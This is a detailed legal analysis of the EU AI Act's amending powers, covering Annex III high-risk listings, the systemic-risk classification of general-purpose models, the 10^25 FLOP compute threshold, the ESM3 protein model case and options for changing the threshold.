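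This could affect cyber risk indirectly. If an assistant became high-risk because customers may use it to screen job applicants, its provider would have to meet Article 9, which requires evaluating risks from foreseeable misuse as well as from intended use. Whether the provider had to consider cyberattacks under the high-risk rules would then depend on whether it allowed customers to use the assistant for recruitment. The provider could avoid the duty by clearly ruling out recruitment and the other listed uses in all its materials.

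The EU can regulate the misuse of general tools. Article 5's new ban on AI-generated sexual abuse material covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards, even if their providers built them for something else. A similar rule for cyberattacks would apply to a general assistant whatever its provider intended. But the Commission cannot add such a rule to Annex III, because Article 7(1) requires an intended use.

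### What a listing would bring

Once a use is on the list, Articles 9 to 15 apply to the systems that providers sell for it. These articles require risk management, data quality, logs, human oversight, technical documentation, usable instructions for deployers, and suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In a recital to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council say these requirements address the risks of bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties, and a lack of transparency.

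Most of this suits the grid agent. Its operator wants to keep the power on, and the danger is that the agent behaves unexpectedly or that an attacker manipulates it. Logs let investigators reconstruct a failure, and human oversight lets control room staff stop the agent.

The same requirements suit a biological design tool badly, because it can be most dangerous when it works as designed. Article 15 requires accuracy, which is as useful to an attacker as to a vaccine researcher. Article 14 relies on a human overseer, but the overseer may be the person who wants to cause harm. The cybersecurity requirement protects the system from outside attack but does little to prevent the system from being used to harm others. Screening users, restricting the most dangerous functions or delaying release would help. A provider might choose such measures under Article 9, the most adaptable of the seven articles,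 but none of the seven specifically requires them.

Logs and human oversight would be useful for automated AI research. But the high-risk requirements are written for a single product that a provider assesses before putting it on the market or into service. They set no limit on how capable the next model may be and never require research to pause.

Article 43(6) lets the Commission tighten compliance checks by delegated act. Providers of most Annex III systems assess themselves, and only biometric systems can currently require a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether the assessors have enough capacity.

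This would probably be the most useful change available for grid agents under the high-risk rules, but it would take more than one delegated act. The Commission would also have to add a code under Article 30(2) to Annex XIV, which sets out what notified bodies can qualify to assess. The annex has codes for biometric systems and regulated products but none for critical infrastructure. It has a code for agentic AI, but an assessor can use it only together with a biometric or product code.

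Outside assessors would still check the system against Articles 9 to 15, but they would have no separate mandate to decide whether anyone should build it.

Listing a use also determines who supervises it. The AI Office is responsible for systems that companies build on their own models, but critical infrastructure is one of the exceptions. So in the area where Article 7 can do most about catastrophic risk, national authorities generally supervise these systems instead of the AI Office, the EU body that knows the models best.

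### Removing uses and changing the exemptions

The Commission cannot make room for catastrophic risks by dropping hiring software from Annex III and concentrating on infrastructure. Article 7(3) lets it remove a use only if the systems concerned no longer pose any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and if the removal would not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law. Finding a more serious risk elsewhere would not show that hiring software meets these conditions.

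Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or prepares an assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

Under Article 6(6), the Commission can add or modify conditions if it has concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. Under Article 6(7), it must delete a condition if such evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain protection. Neither change may lower the overall level of protection.

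Deleting the condition on preparatory tasks might matter for agents that draft plans for a human to approve. But it would add fewer systems than one might expect, because the European Commission already reads the exemptions narrowly. It assesses linked components, including agents that coordinate with one another, as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider cannot escape the rules by splitting a grid agent into harmless-looking modules. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the draft guidelines also deny the preparatory exemption to a system that gives a specific recommendation. A change to Article 6(3) also affects only systems already on the high-risk list, so it would not cover biological design or automated AI research.

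### Can the Commission act before December 2027?

Article 7 is in Chapter III, Section 1, which the Omnibus postponed along with the high-risk requirements. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* page therefore gives 2 December 2027 as the article's starting date for Annex III. On a literal reading, the Commission cannot use its Article 7 power for another year.

Article 97 gives the Commission the power to amend the list for five years from 1 August 2024, and Parliament and the Council repeated that date in the regulation that postponed Chapter III. If the Commission did not use the power until December 2027, three years and four months of the five years would have passed.

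The stated reasons for the delay also suggest that the power to amend the list starts earlier. Missing standards and unprepared authorities make it harder for providers to comply, but they do not stop the Commission from amending the list. The European Parliament and Council also set the new dates "as regards AI systems classified as high-risk", whereas Article 7 concerns systems not yet classified that way. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission wrote in the present tense that it "is also empowered" to add uses, and mentioned no waiting period.

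There are two decent arguments on the other side. First, Parliament and Council exempted one provision of Section 1 from the delay, Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to publish the classification guidelines, and they could have exempted Article 7 in the same sentence but did not. Second, the date in Article 97 may mean little, because it is the same for all twelve original powers even though the articles containing them start to apply at different times.

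The law is probably best read as allowing the Commission to adopt a delegated act now, as long as the new entry binds nobody before 2 December 2027. No court has ruled on this question, and a company that disliked the entry would certainly raise it.

Waiting would delay an act by months rather than years. If the Commission adopted and notified the act on 2 December 2027, it would enter into force in late March 2028, or in late June if Parliament or the Council extended the objection period. Expert consultation and drafting can begin immediately on either reading.

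Those months could matter because of the exemption for systems already on the market. If a provider sells the first unit of a grid agent before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling units of the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Agents intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the provider updates the product often, the exemption may not last long, but the provider has a reason to describe each update as minor.

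### Who can add a ninth area?

The Commission's 2021 proposal already allowed the Commission to add high-risk uses only within the existing areas. Parliament's amendments, adopted on 14 June 2023 and published as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), would have let the Commission add or modify whole areas as well as individual uses. eucrim's *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act* also notes that Parliament wanted both the areas and the uses kept under ongoing review because the technology was changing so quickly.

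In the final Act, the negotiators kept the restriction on the Commission's power and left the addition of new areas to the review clause. This makes a broad reading of the existing headings riskier. If the Commission stretched "critical infrastructure" to include protein design, an opponent could argue in court that Parliament had sought to give the Commission power over the areas themselves and that the final Act left that power out.

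Parliament's version might not have survived a legal challenge anyway. Deciding which parts of social and economic life need strict AI rules looks much more like an essential element of the law than adding a use to an area the legislature has already chosen does.

Under the review clause, set out on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must assess once a year whether Annex III and the list of prohibitions need amending, and send its findings to Parliament and Council. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also evaluate whether Annex III needs new or wider area headings. If it concludes that such changes are necessary, it must propose legislation.

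The AI Office has some influence over this process because Article 112(11) requires it to develop a method for evaluating risk levels and considering new uses and headings. If the method gave proper weight to rare but extreme harms, a biotechnology heading would be more likely to appear in the 2028 evaluation. The method must still follow the Act's criteria, and it guides the reviews but does not itself change Annex III.

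The Commission can propose an amendment whenever it considers one necessary, without waiting for 2028. If the amendment added a ninth heading for biotechnology or AI development, the Commission could then list design tools or automated research under it by delegated act. General assistants that people misuse for cyberattacks would still not count as high-risk, because the Act would still classify systems by their intended purpose.

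## How does a model come to count as posing systemic risk, and what can the Commission change?

The rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of the provider's intended use, so they can cover a general assistant that helps with cyberattacks. Whether the provider has to assess and mitigate systemic risks depends mainly on how capable the model is compared with others.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways for a general-purpose model to become a systemic-risk model. The model can have high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities at least equal to those of the leading general-purpose models. Or the Commission can designate the model by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

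Article 51(2) adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the elementary calculations a computer performs). The total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. The recital describes computation as only "one of the relevant approximations" of capability and the figure as an initial threshold. The threshold can miss models that have high-impact capabilities and include models that lack them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes it as the most concrete of several ways to identify systemic-risk models.

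| | High-impact capabilities | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 51(1)(a) | Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) |
| Who starts | The provider, by notifying the Commission | The Commission, alone or after an alert from the scientific panel |
| Duties begin | When the model meets the condition | When the Commission informs the provider |
| Way out | Arguments submitted with the notification | Reassessment, after six months at the earliest |

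### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52 (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page) requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing power long before a large training run, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that providers should estimate the total they will use before the run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must report it and explain how they calculated it.

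The Act ties notification to high-impact capabilities, but until a delegated act adds other triggers, the Commission expects notification only when a model passes the compute threshold or when a company substantially modifies someone else's systemic-risk model. Suppose a developer matched the capabilities of the best models with a model trained on 5×10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The model would pose systemic risk under the Act, but on the Commission's reading the developer would not have to notify it.

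When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission considers whether it "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the criteria as qualitative and discretionary. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides, and end if it accepts the arguments. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

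Safeguards do not count as grounds for an exemption, because in the Commission's view a model still poses risks that its provider has mitigated. Hacker and colleagues argue instead that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk, and that a model with near-perfect guardrails might pose none. The Commission has the better argument, because if guardrails exempted a model, its provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain them.

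### Designation, reassessment and the list

When it designates a model, the Commission must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), the quality or size of the data set, and the computation used. It also lists the kinds of input and output, evaluations of what the model can do, its autonomy and access to tools, and its reach among businesses and end users. None of these is a required threshold. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so the Commission can designate a model that used little computation if the other criteria support designation strongly enough.

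The word "impact" in Article 51(1)(b) further widens the range of models that can count as posing systemic risk. The European Commission accepts on its page *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that models below the state of the art may pose such risks through their reach, their scalability or the software that developers build around them.

The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notification. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

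A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can request reassessment six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 has no such procedure for models that qualified through their high-impact capabilities.

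The Commission must also publish and regularly update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but Article 52(6) sets no deadline for the first version. As of early December 2026, no list or designation of any model was publicly known. Without the list, outsiders cannot easily check which models the Commission treats as covered or whose arguments it has accepted.

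### What the two amending powers allow

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds in Article 51(1) and (2) and to supplement benchmarks and indicators. The Commission's *General FAQ* likewise says the Commission "must adjust" the compute threshold when necessary. The stated purpose is to make the thresholds "reflect the state of the art", and the Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons for change.

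That purpose limits what the Commission can do. If better algorithms let developers match the leading models with 10^24 operations, the Commission could lower the threshold to 10^24. Its case would be much weaker if its reason for lowering the threshold were that models well behind the frontier are already too dangerous. The same purpose supports raising the threshold whenever the leading models pull ahead.

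The reference to "thresholds" in paragraph 1 is puzzling, because that paragraph contains no number. Even if high-impact capabilities are themselves the threshold, and the Commission may therefore rewrite the test, their definition would still stand in Article 3, which no delegated act can change, and the decision to regulate the most advanced models looks like an essential element of the law.

Article 52(4), by contrast, allows but does not oblige the Commission to amend Annex XIII "by specifying and updating the criteria". Updating may include adding a criterion when technology changes, but the wording leaves this uncertain. The Act is more explicit elsewhere. For example, Article 7(1) lets the Commission add or modify high-risk uses, and Article 7(3) lets it remove them.

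Three possible changes show how far the powers extend.

The Commission could add a **capability threshold**, presuming high-impact capabilities in any general-purpose model that scores above a certain level on a set of tests. This is the easiest change to justify, because Article 51(1)(a) already refers to benchmarks and recital 111 provides for them to supplement the compute threshold. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published six expert reports on how to categorise models (JRC, 2025), which could provide some of the technical groundwork.

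The legal form is less certain. The power over benchmarks is a power to supplement, so the Commission should put the tests in a separate act without changing the wording of Article 51. A presumption based on benchmarks that is as strong as the one for computation might also need the power to amend thresholds. The Commission seems confident that it can do this, since its guidelines treat future benchmarks as possible triggers for notification and its questions-and-answers page mentions introducing additional thresholds.

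A capability threshold would also close the notification gap. The developer that matched the best models with 5×10^24 operations would have to notify the Commission once its model reached the required score, or once it knew that the model would reach it.

If the Commission wanted to cover models that provide biological uplift, meaning extra help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the safest route would be Annex XIII. The annex already includes evaluations of a model's capabilities, so a delegated act could specify that these include tests of biological uplift. Recital 111 supports this, since it says that tools and benchmarks should be strong predictors of systemic risk as well as of capability.

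But a criterion in Annex XIII only guides a decision about an individual model. The Commission would still have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It could not set a rule that every model above a fixed level of biological uplift automatically counts as posing systemic risk, even if the model is weak in other respects.

Article 51(3) might allow a benchmark of biological capability that triggers the presumption, because Article 3(64) does not say that a model must match the most advanced models in every field. The Commission could argue that matching them in one dangerous field is enough. An opponent would reply that the definition compares general-purpose models as a whole, and that under the recital benchmarks should also predict generality. The Commission's argument is reasonable but untested, and it would be stronger if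 the biological test were one of several.

**Removing computation altogether** would probably exceed the Commission's power. The Commission may amend thresholds so that they reflect the state of the art, which assumes that there will still be thresholds, although a power to amend can in principle include a power to delete. The recital says that the compute threshold should be "adjusted" and "supplemented", and does not mention abolishing it. The Commission could make computation matter less by adding good capability tests. If it raised the compute threshold so high that no model could reach it, a court might well treat this as deleting the threshold.

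The Commission has shown more interest in the compute threshold than in the designation criteria in Annex XIII. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had given those criteria lower priority for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists the review of the compute threshold among the work the Commission kept.

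### Can a dangerous model fall out of scope?

The main difficulty in using these powers against catastrophic risk is the definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64), which compares models with one another and sets no absolute level of danger. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that the term does not refer to a fixed level, and it expects the level to change over time.

Suppose that a model released in 2026 could give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, and that by 2028 the best models are far ahead of it. Another company then trains a model with the same abilities as the 2026 one. No presumption applies if training used less than 10^25 operations. If it used more, the company can argue that its model is not among the most advanced at the time of notification, when the Commission makes the comparison, and does not have to show that the model is harmless.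 Without high-impact capabilities, a model cannot pose systemic risk in the legal sense, even if it can help someone make a pathogen.

Hacker and colleagues think the middle reading of "specific" prevails. That reading makes this worse, because a risk stops being systemic once weaker models pose it to roughly the same degree. A dangerous capability could therefore drop out of the definition by becoming common.

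The status of the original 2026 model is less clear. Hacker and colleagues think it can lose its classification as newer models overtake it, although its risks and uses have not changed. They call this the "moving target problem" and add that when capabilities plateau, it becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced.

On one reading, an older model remains classified as posing systemic risk even after competitors surpass it. The presumption in Article 51(2) depends on how much computation was used in training, which does not change when a competitor releases a better model. Article 52(2) allows the provider to rebut the presumption "with its notification", which suggests one opportunity at the start rather than a continuing right to contest it. Article 52(5) allows later reassessment, but only for designated models. Those models would hardly need a procedure with waiting periods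 and a requirement of new reasons if classification lapsed automatically once better models appeared.

The Commission's guidelines fit this reading fairly well. They treat a model as one model from the start of its large pre-training run through all later development by the same provider, and they require the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout.

The text also offers support for the other side. Article 51(1)(a) covers a model that "has" high-impact capabilities, in the present tense, and the Commission must keep its list up to date. The Commission has also written that the models which count may change as the state of the art evolves and society adapts. A provider could add that it would be unfair to give designated models a way to lose that status and deny one to models that qualified through the threshold.

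For models already classified, the better reading is probably that they stay classified, because this explains why the Act has a reassessment procedure and why that procedure is limited. It also gives providers more certainty than a status that could lapse without any decision. No court has ruled on this. The reading does much less to keep older models classified if the Commission raises the compute threshold, since a model between the old and new thresholds would lose the presumption that supported its classification. The Commission could try to prevent this by including a clause in the delegated act that preserves the status of models already notified.

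The reading does not help with a new model whose capabilities are old but dangerous. For such a model, the Commission's best option is to interpret "the most advanced models" broadly, as a group that extends some way behind the leader. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed a group of about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. The Commission could also designate a weaker model on the basis of its impact if very many people or businesses use it. That would not help with a specialised model that has few users but could assist an attack.

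Parliament and the Council would have to change the definition to introduce a test based on absolute danger. Hacker and colleagues propose separating the concept of systemic risk from the criteria for applying extra duties to a model. Legislators could then use computation, benchmark scores, release date or company size to limit which models the duties cover, without implying that other models are safe.

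### The ESM3 case

ESM3, a family of protein models, is a hard case for the designation power. A user gives the model part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it predicts the missing parts. This makes it useful for designing medicines, and possibly toxins or pathogens.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. It concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. These judgements are subjective and based on ESM3's documentation rather than experiments. The paper also cites researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to real-world risk.

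The paper puts ESM3's training compute at 1.07×10^24 operations, about a tenth of the threshold, so the Commission would have to designate the model for it to count as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII offers some support for designation, since it names biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs. The paper also argues that ESM3 is state of the art in protein design and that its help with weapons is a high-impact capability.

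The paper attributes the computation figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download, but the figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token (a small unit of training data), training the smallest version on the 771 billion tokens the paper reports would have taken only about 6.5×10^21 operations. The largest version is available only through an online service with safety filters, so the version an attacker could most easily obtain is much further from every threshold than the paper suggests.

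The most serious objection is that ESM3 may not be a general-purpose model, in which case the Commission cannot designate it. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, but ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also list models of weather or physical systems as examples that fall outside the definition if they can perform only a narrow set of tasks.

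The paper replies that ESM3 performs many tasks within biology, such as predicting structures, generating new sequences and annotating functions. It points out that a recital treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, as general. The guidelines do not bind courts, and they allow for exceptional models that are general without meeting the usual criterion. An earlier statement by the European Commission also supports the argument. Before adopting the guidelines, the Commission wrote that a model could be general within a single modality if that modality was flexible enough, even if the developer had specialised the model for tasks in one domain.

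The reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII suggests, but does not establish, that a biological model could qualify. The reference would still have a purpose if it covered only large language models that also handle genetic data.

Even if ESM3 is general-purpose, the Commission would have to show that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 leads in one field but cannot do most of what those models do, so the Commission would need to argue that equivalence in a single dangerous field is enough, as it would for a biological benchmark. Article 2(6) is another obstacle, because its exemption for scientific research covers models as well as systems. A version that the developer offers solely for research might be exempt, though a commercial service would have more trouble qualifying.

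The paper concludes that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way. Designating the largest version would be a defensible test case, but the Commission could easily lose because courts would give it little latitude to interpret "general-purpose".

A delegated act cannot settle the question, because the Commission's power to amend Annex XIII does not extend to the definition in Article 3. The Commission could revise its guidelines to recognise generality within one scientific field, which would at least make its position clearer. The paper also suggests amending Article 51, which would need new legislation, so that the Commission can designate a model that meets the Annex XIII criteria even if it is not general-purpose.

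Even a successful designation of the smallest version would come late. Developers usually reduce this kind of risk by restricting who can use the model, but they cannot restrict copies that people have already downloaded.

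## Would a different threshold pick out the most dangerous models?

The largest version of ESM3 used about a tenth of the training computation that triggers the presumption of high-impact capabilities. If the Commission lowered the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 operations, ESM3 would exceed it, provided it counts as a general-purpose model. Many models that are of no use to anyone planning an attack would exceed it too. France and Germany want the Commission to raise the threshold instead. Whether either change would help depends on how closely training computation tracks danger.

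### Why the Act counts operations

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the "scaling laws" for language models. As developers add computation and data to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, the model's errors fall by an amount they can roughly forecast. Models that predict text better also tend to do better at practical tasks such as programming, though this relationship is looser.

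Computation is also a practical measure for regulators. A company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Very large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so a high threshold affects only the few companies that can afford them. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a regulator with limited staff a definite cutoff. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat the threshold as an imprecise first filter that picks out models for closer examination.

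For a standard language model, the usual estimate is:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula counts only the parameters used.

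| Model | Calculation | Operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) | 6.3×10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) | 3.6×10^25 | Yes | No |

The second result is close to a real case. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8×10^25 FLOP. The smaller model in the table would cross 10^25 if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens, and the larger one would need about 42 trillion to cross 10^26.

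When a developer keeps these numbers secret, outsiders can estimate the total number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 6×10^25 operations.

### How well does computation track capability and danger?

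Epoch AI has indirectly tested the link between computation and capability. It uses benchmark scores to estimate the computation behind some models whose developers don't disclose it, and it checked this method on models whose computation it knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9×10^24 operations, below the threshold, but the estimate based on its scores was 1.5×10^25, above the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B had lower scores than its computation would predict.

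With an error of that size, the threshold can still separate a small model from a giant one, but it is a poor guide to models near 10^25. The test also doesn't measure danger directly, because its benchmarks cover abilities such as general knowledge and mathematics. Two models with the same training computation and similar scores can pose very different risks if one developer removed virology papers from the training data, or if one model is free to download and the other runs behind a monitored service.

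The relationship between computation and capability also changes as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a capability that took 10^25 operations in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the Act, would take about 4×10^23 in December 2026. The paper's margin of error, a halving time of 5 to 14 months, gives a range of 7×10^22 to 1.7×10^24. The estimate is only a rough guide because it measures how well models predict text and predates the current reasoning models.

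At the central rate, the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, built with 2026 methods, would perform like a 2023 model trained with about 1.4×10^26 operations. That is fourteen times the threshold, yet the presumption would not apply to the 2026 model.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the threshold correctly excludes a model that is far less capable than those, but this exclusion is a serious gap for someone worried about catastrophic risk.

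The unchanged threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 operations. A model just above the threshold was trained with about 2% of that amount.

### Capability that the threshold does not count

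In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Developers rely on it heavily for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The computation involved counts toward the threshold, because Article 51 refers to the cumulative computation used for training. But the formula above underestimates this computation, since the model must also generate every attempt, and outsiders rarely know how many attempts there were. Epoch AI gives no figure for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, although it believes both exceed 10^25.

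The computation a model uses to answer questions is a bigger gap. A model can often do better by thinking for longer or by producing many answers and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times more computation than usual on answers can make up for using about 100 times less in training. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26 on some tasks. Caputo doubts that the Act's wording covers this, and he is probably right, because answering a question does not train the model. The expense discourages companies with millions of users from relying on this method, but an attacker may need only a few good answers.

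Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar kinds of reuse cut training compute by up to a factor of ten, so a student trained with 10^24 operations might equal a model that would otherwise need 10^25. The Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but a teacher with 400 billion parameters needs only about 8×10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the Act leaves it unclear whether the teacher's own training counts if the teacher is below the threshold. They also find that growing a large model out of a smaller one, instead of starting from scratch, cuts compute by 20% to 76%.

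Fine-tuning, or further training on selected data, usually has little effect on a model's general abilities but can greatly improve narrow ones. In the three families of models that Pistillo and Villalobos compare, fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original computation. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's systemic-risk model becomes a provider with its own duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that is 1.2×10^25 operations. An earlier draft set the threshold at a third of 10^25, and Out-Law News reported that the AI Office assumed no existing modification would reach even that. A small firm could therefore make a model much better at one dangerous task without taking on any duties under Article 55.

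The estimates of these savings are rough because most come from experiments run for other purposes. But each saving lets a developer reach a given level of ability with less training computation, which makes the threshold more likely to miss a capable model.

### How many models are above the threshold?

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 operations. The newest entries date from about mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 must be higher. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as precise and ten as speculative, and it names 22 more models that it cannot rule out. For mid-2025, counting only the precise estimates would give 9 models, while counting all 33 plus the 22 possible ones would give 55, which helps explain why published totals disagree.

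The 33 models come from twelve developers. That is within the 5 to 15 providers that the drafters of the Code's safety chapter had in mind, so by this measure the threshold was still working roughly as intended in mid-2025.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028. Pistillo and Villalobos, also using Epoch AI's data, counted around 20 in December 2024. The count rose to 33 by mid-2025, an increase of about two a month. At that rate, the total would reach roughly 120 by the end of 2028, near the bottom of the forecast. Growth is probably speeding up, though. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

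Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and 235 by 2030. The total would be higher, because "notable" covers only models that are, for example, highly cited or state of the art. The mid-2025 list has two models with estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. Another eight have no compute estimate, which makes the projection hard to check.

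### Four ways to change the threshold

| Option | What it would cover | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raise it to 10^26 | The very largest models | Most models now above the threshold, and every small but dangerous one |
| Lower it to 10^24 | More efficient and distilled models, along with many harmless ones | Models that owe their ability to computation at the time of use |
| Tie it to the frontier | A fairly steady number of leading models | New models with old but dangerous abilities |
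| Add capability tests | Any general-purpose model that scores high enough | Dangers that nobody has a good test for |

If the threshold were raised to 10^26, 23 of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate would fall below it, including GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The best safety argument for this change is that new dangers usually appear first in the largest models, and the AI Office could concentrate its staff on them. The Commission could still designate a smaller model, but it would have to find that model itself, whereas today the provider has to notify the Commission.

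Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would also reduce the AI Office's workload only briefly. If the computation used to train frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow tenfold in about 17 months. By Epoch AI's median projection, about as many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 as exceeded 10^25 in mid-2025.

A threshold of 10^24 operations would cover more of the efficient models, but the AI Office would have to deal with far more notifications, many from small companies and about models that threaten no one. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10^23 in May 2025, though only some of them exceed 10^24. The legal case is also weak, because the Commission would have to show that models trained with 10^24 operations can match today's leading models, not just those of 2023.

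The Commission could instead set the threshold relative to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. With Grok 4 as the reference, the threshold would be 5×10^25 FLOP, and four of the 25 models with compute estimates would exceed it. Epoch AI's projections suggest that the workload would stay manageable. It projects that about 11 notable models a year would exceed such a threshold by 2030, although its scenarios range from 3 to 56.

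This option fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities best, but that fit is also its main weakness for addressing catastrophic risk. If one company trained a model ten times larger than any before it, the threshold would rise tenfold for everyone, and competitors' next models could fall outside the presumption without being any safer. The Commission would also depend on a number that the leading company may keep secret. It could reduce both problems by updating the figure once a year on the scientific panel's advice.

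Capability tests measure what a model can do, so they also cover capability gained through distillation or better algorithms. They can account for computation at the time of use if the rules specify how long a model may work on each task. Good tests are hard to maintain, however, because leading models soon reach the top scores and developers can train for a known test. A provider that never runs the test may also not know that it has to notify the Commission.

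The effect of a capability test depends on whether it can only add models to the rules or can also exempt them. If the Act covered any model that exceeded either the compute threshold or a set score on the test, it would cover more of the dangerous small models. If a low score could exempt a model above the compute threshold, the Act would cover fewer large models. People who agree that the Act should measure capability can therefore disagree about whether it should cover more models or fewer.

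The most useful rule for catastrophic risk would keep a compute threshold, because it gives warning before training starts, and add capability tests to cover models below that threshold. The tests would have to measure dangerous abilities in biology and cyber offence as well as general abilities, though it is unsettled whether the Act's definition allows this.

### Who wants which change?

In January 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported that the French government wanted a new threshold by 2 August that year, when the model rules began to apply. By July, France and Germany were both pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France's interest is easy to understand, because the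 only EU company on Epoch AI's list is Mistral, which is French, and a threshold of 10^26 would exclude both of its listed models, estimated at 1.1×10^25 and 2.1×10^25.

Heise's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reports that the German government has also proposed revising the criteria for classing a model as having high-impact capabilities. That could be a bigger change than a new numerical threshold.

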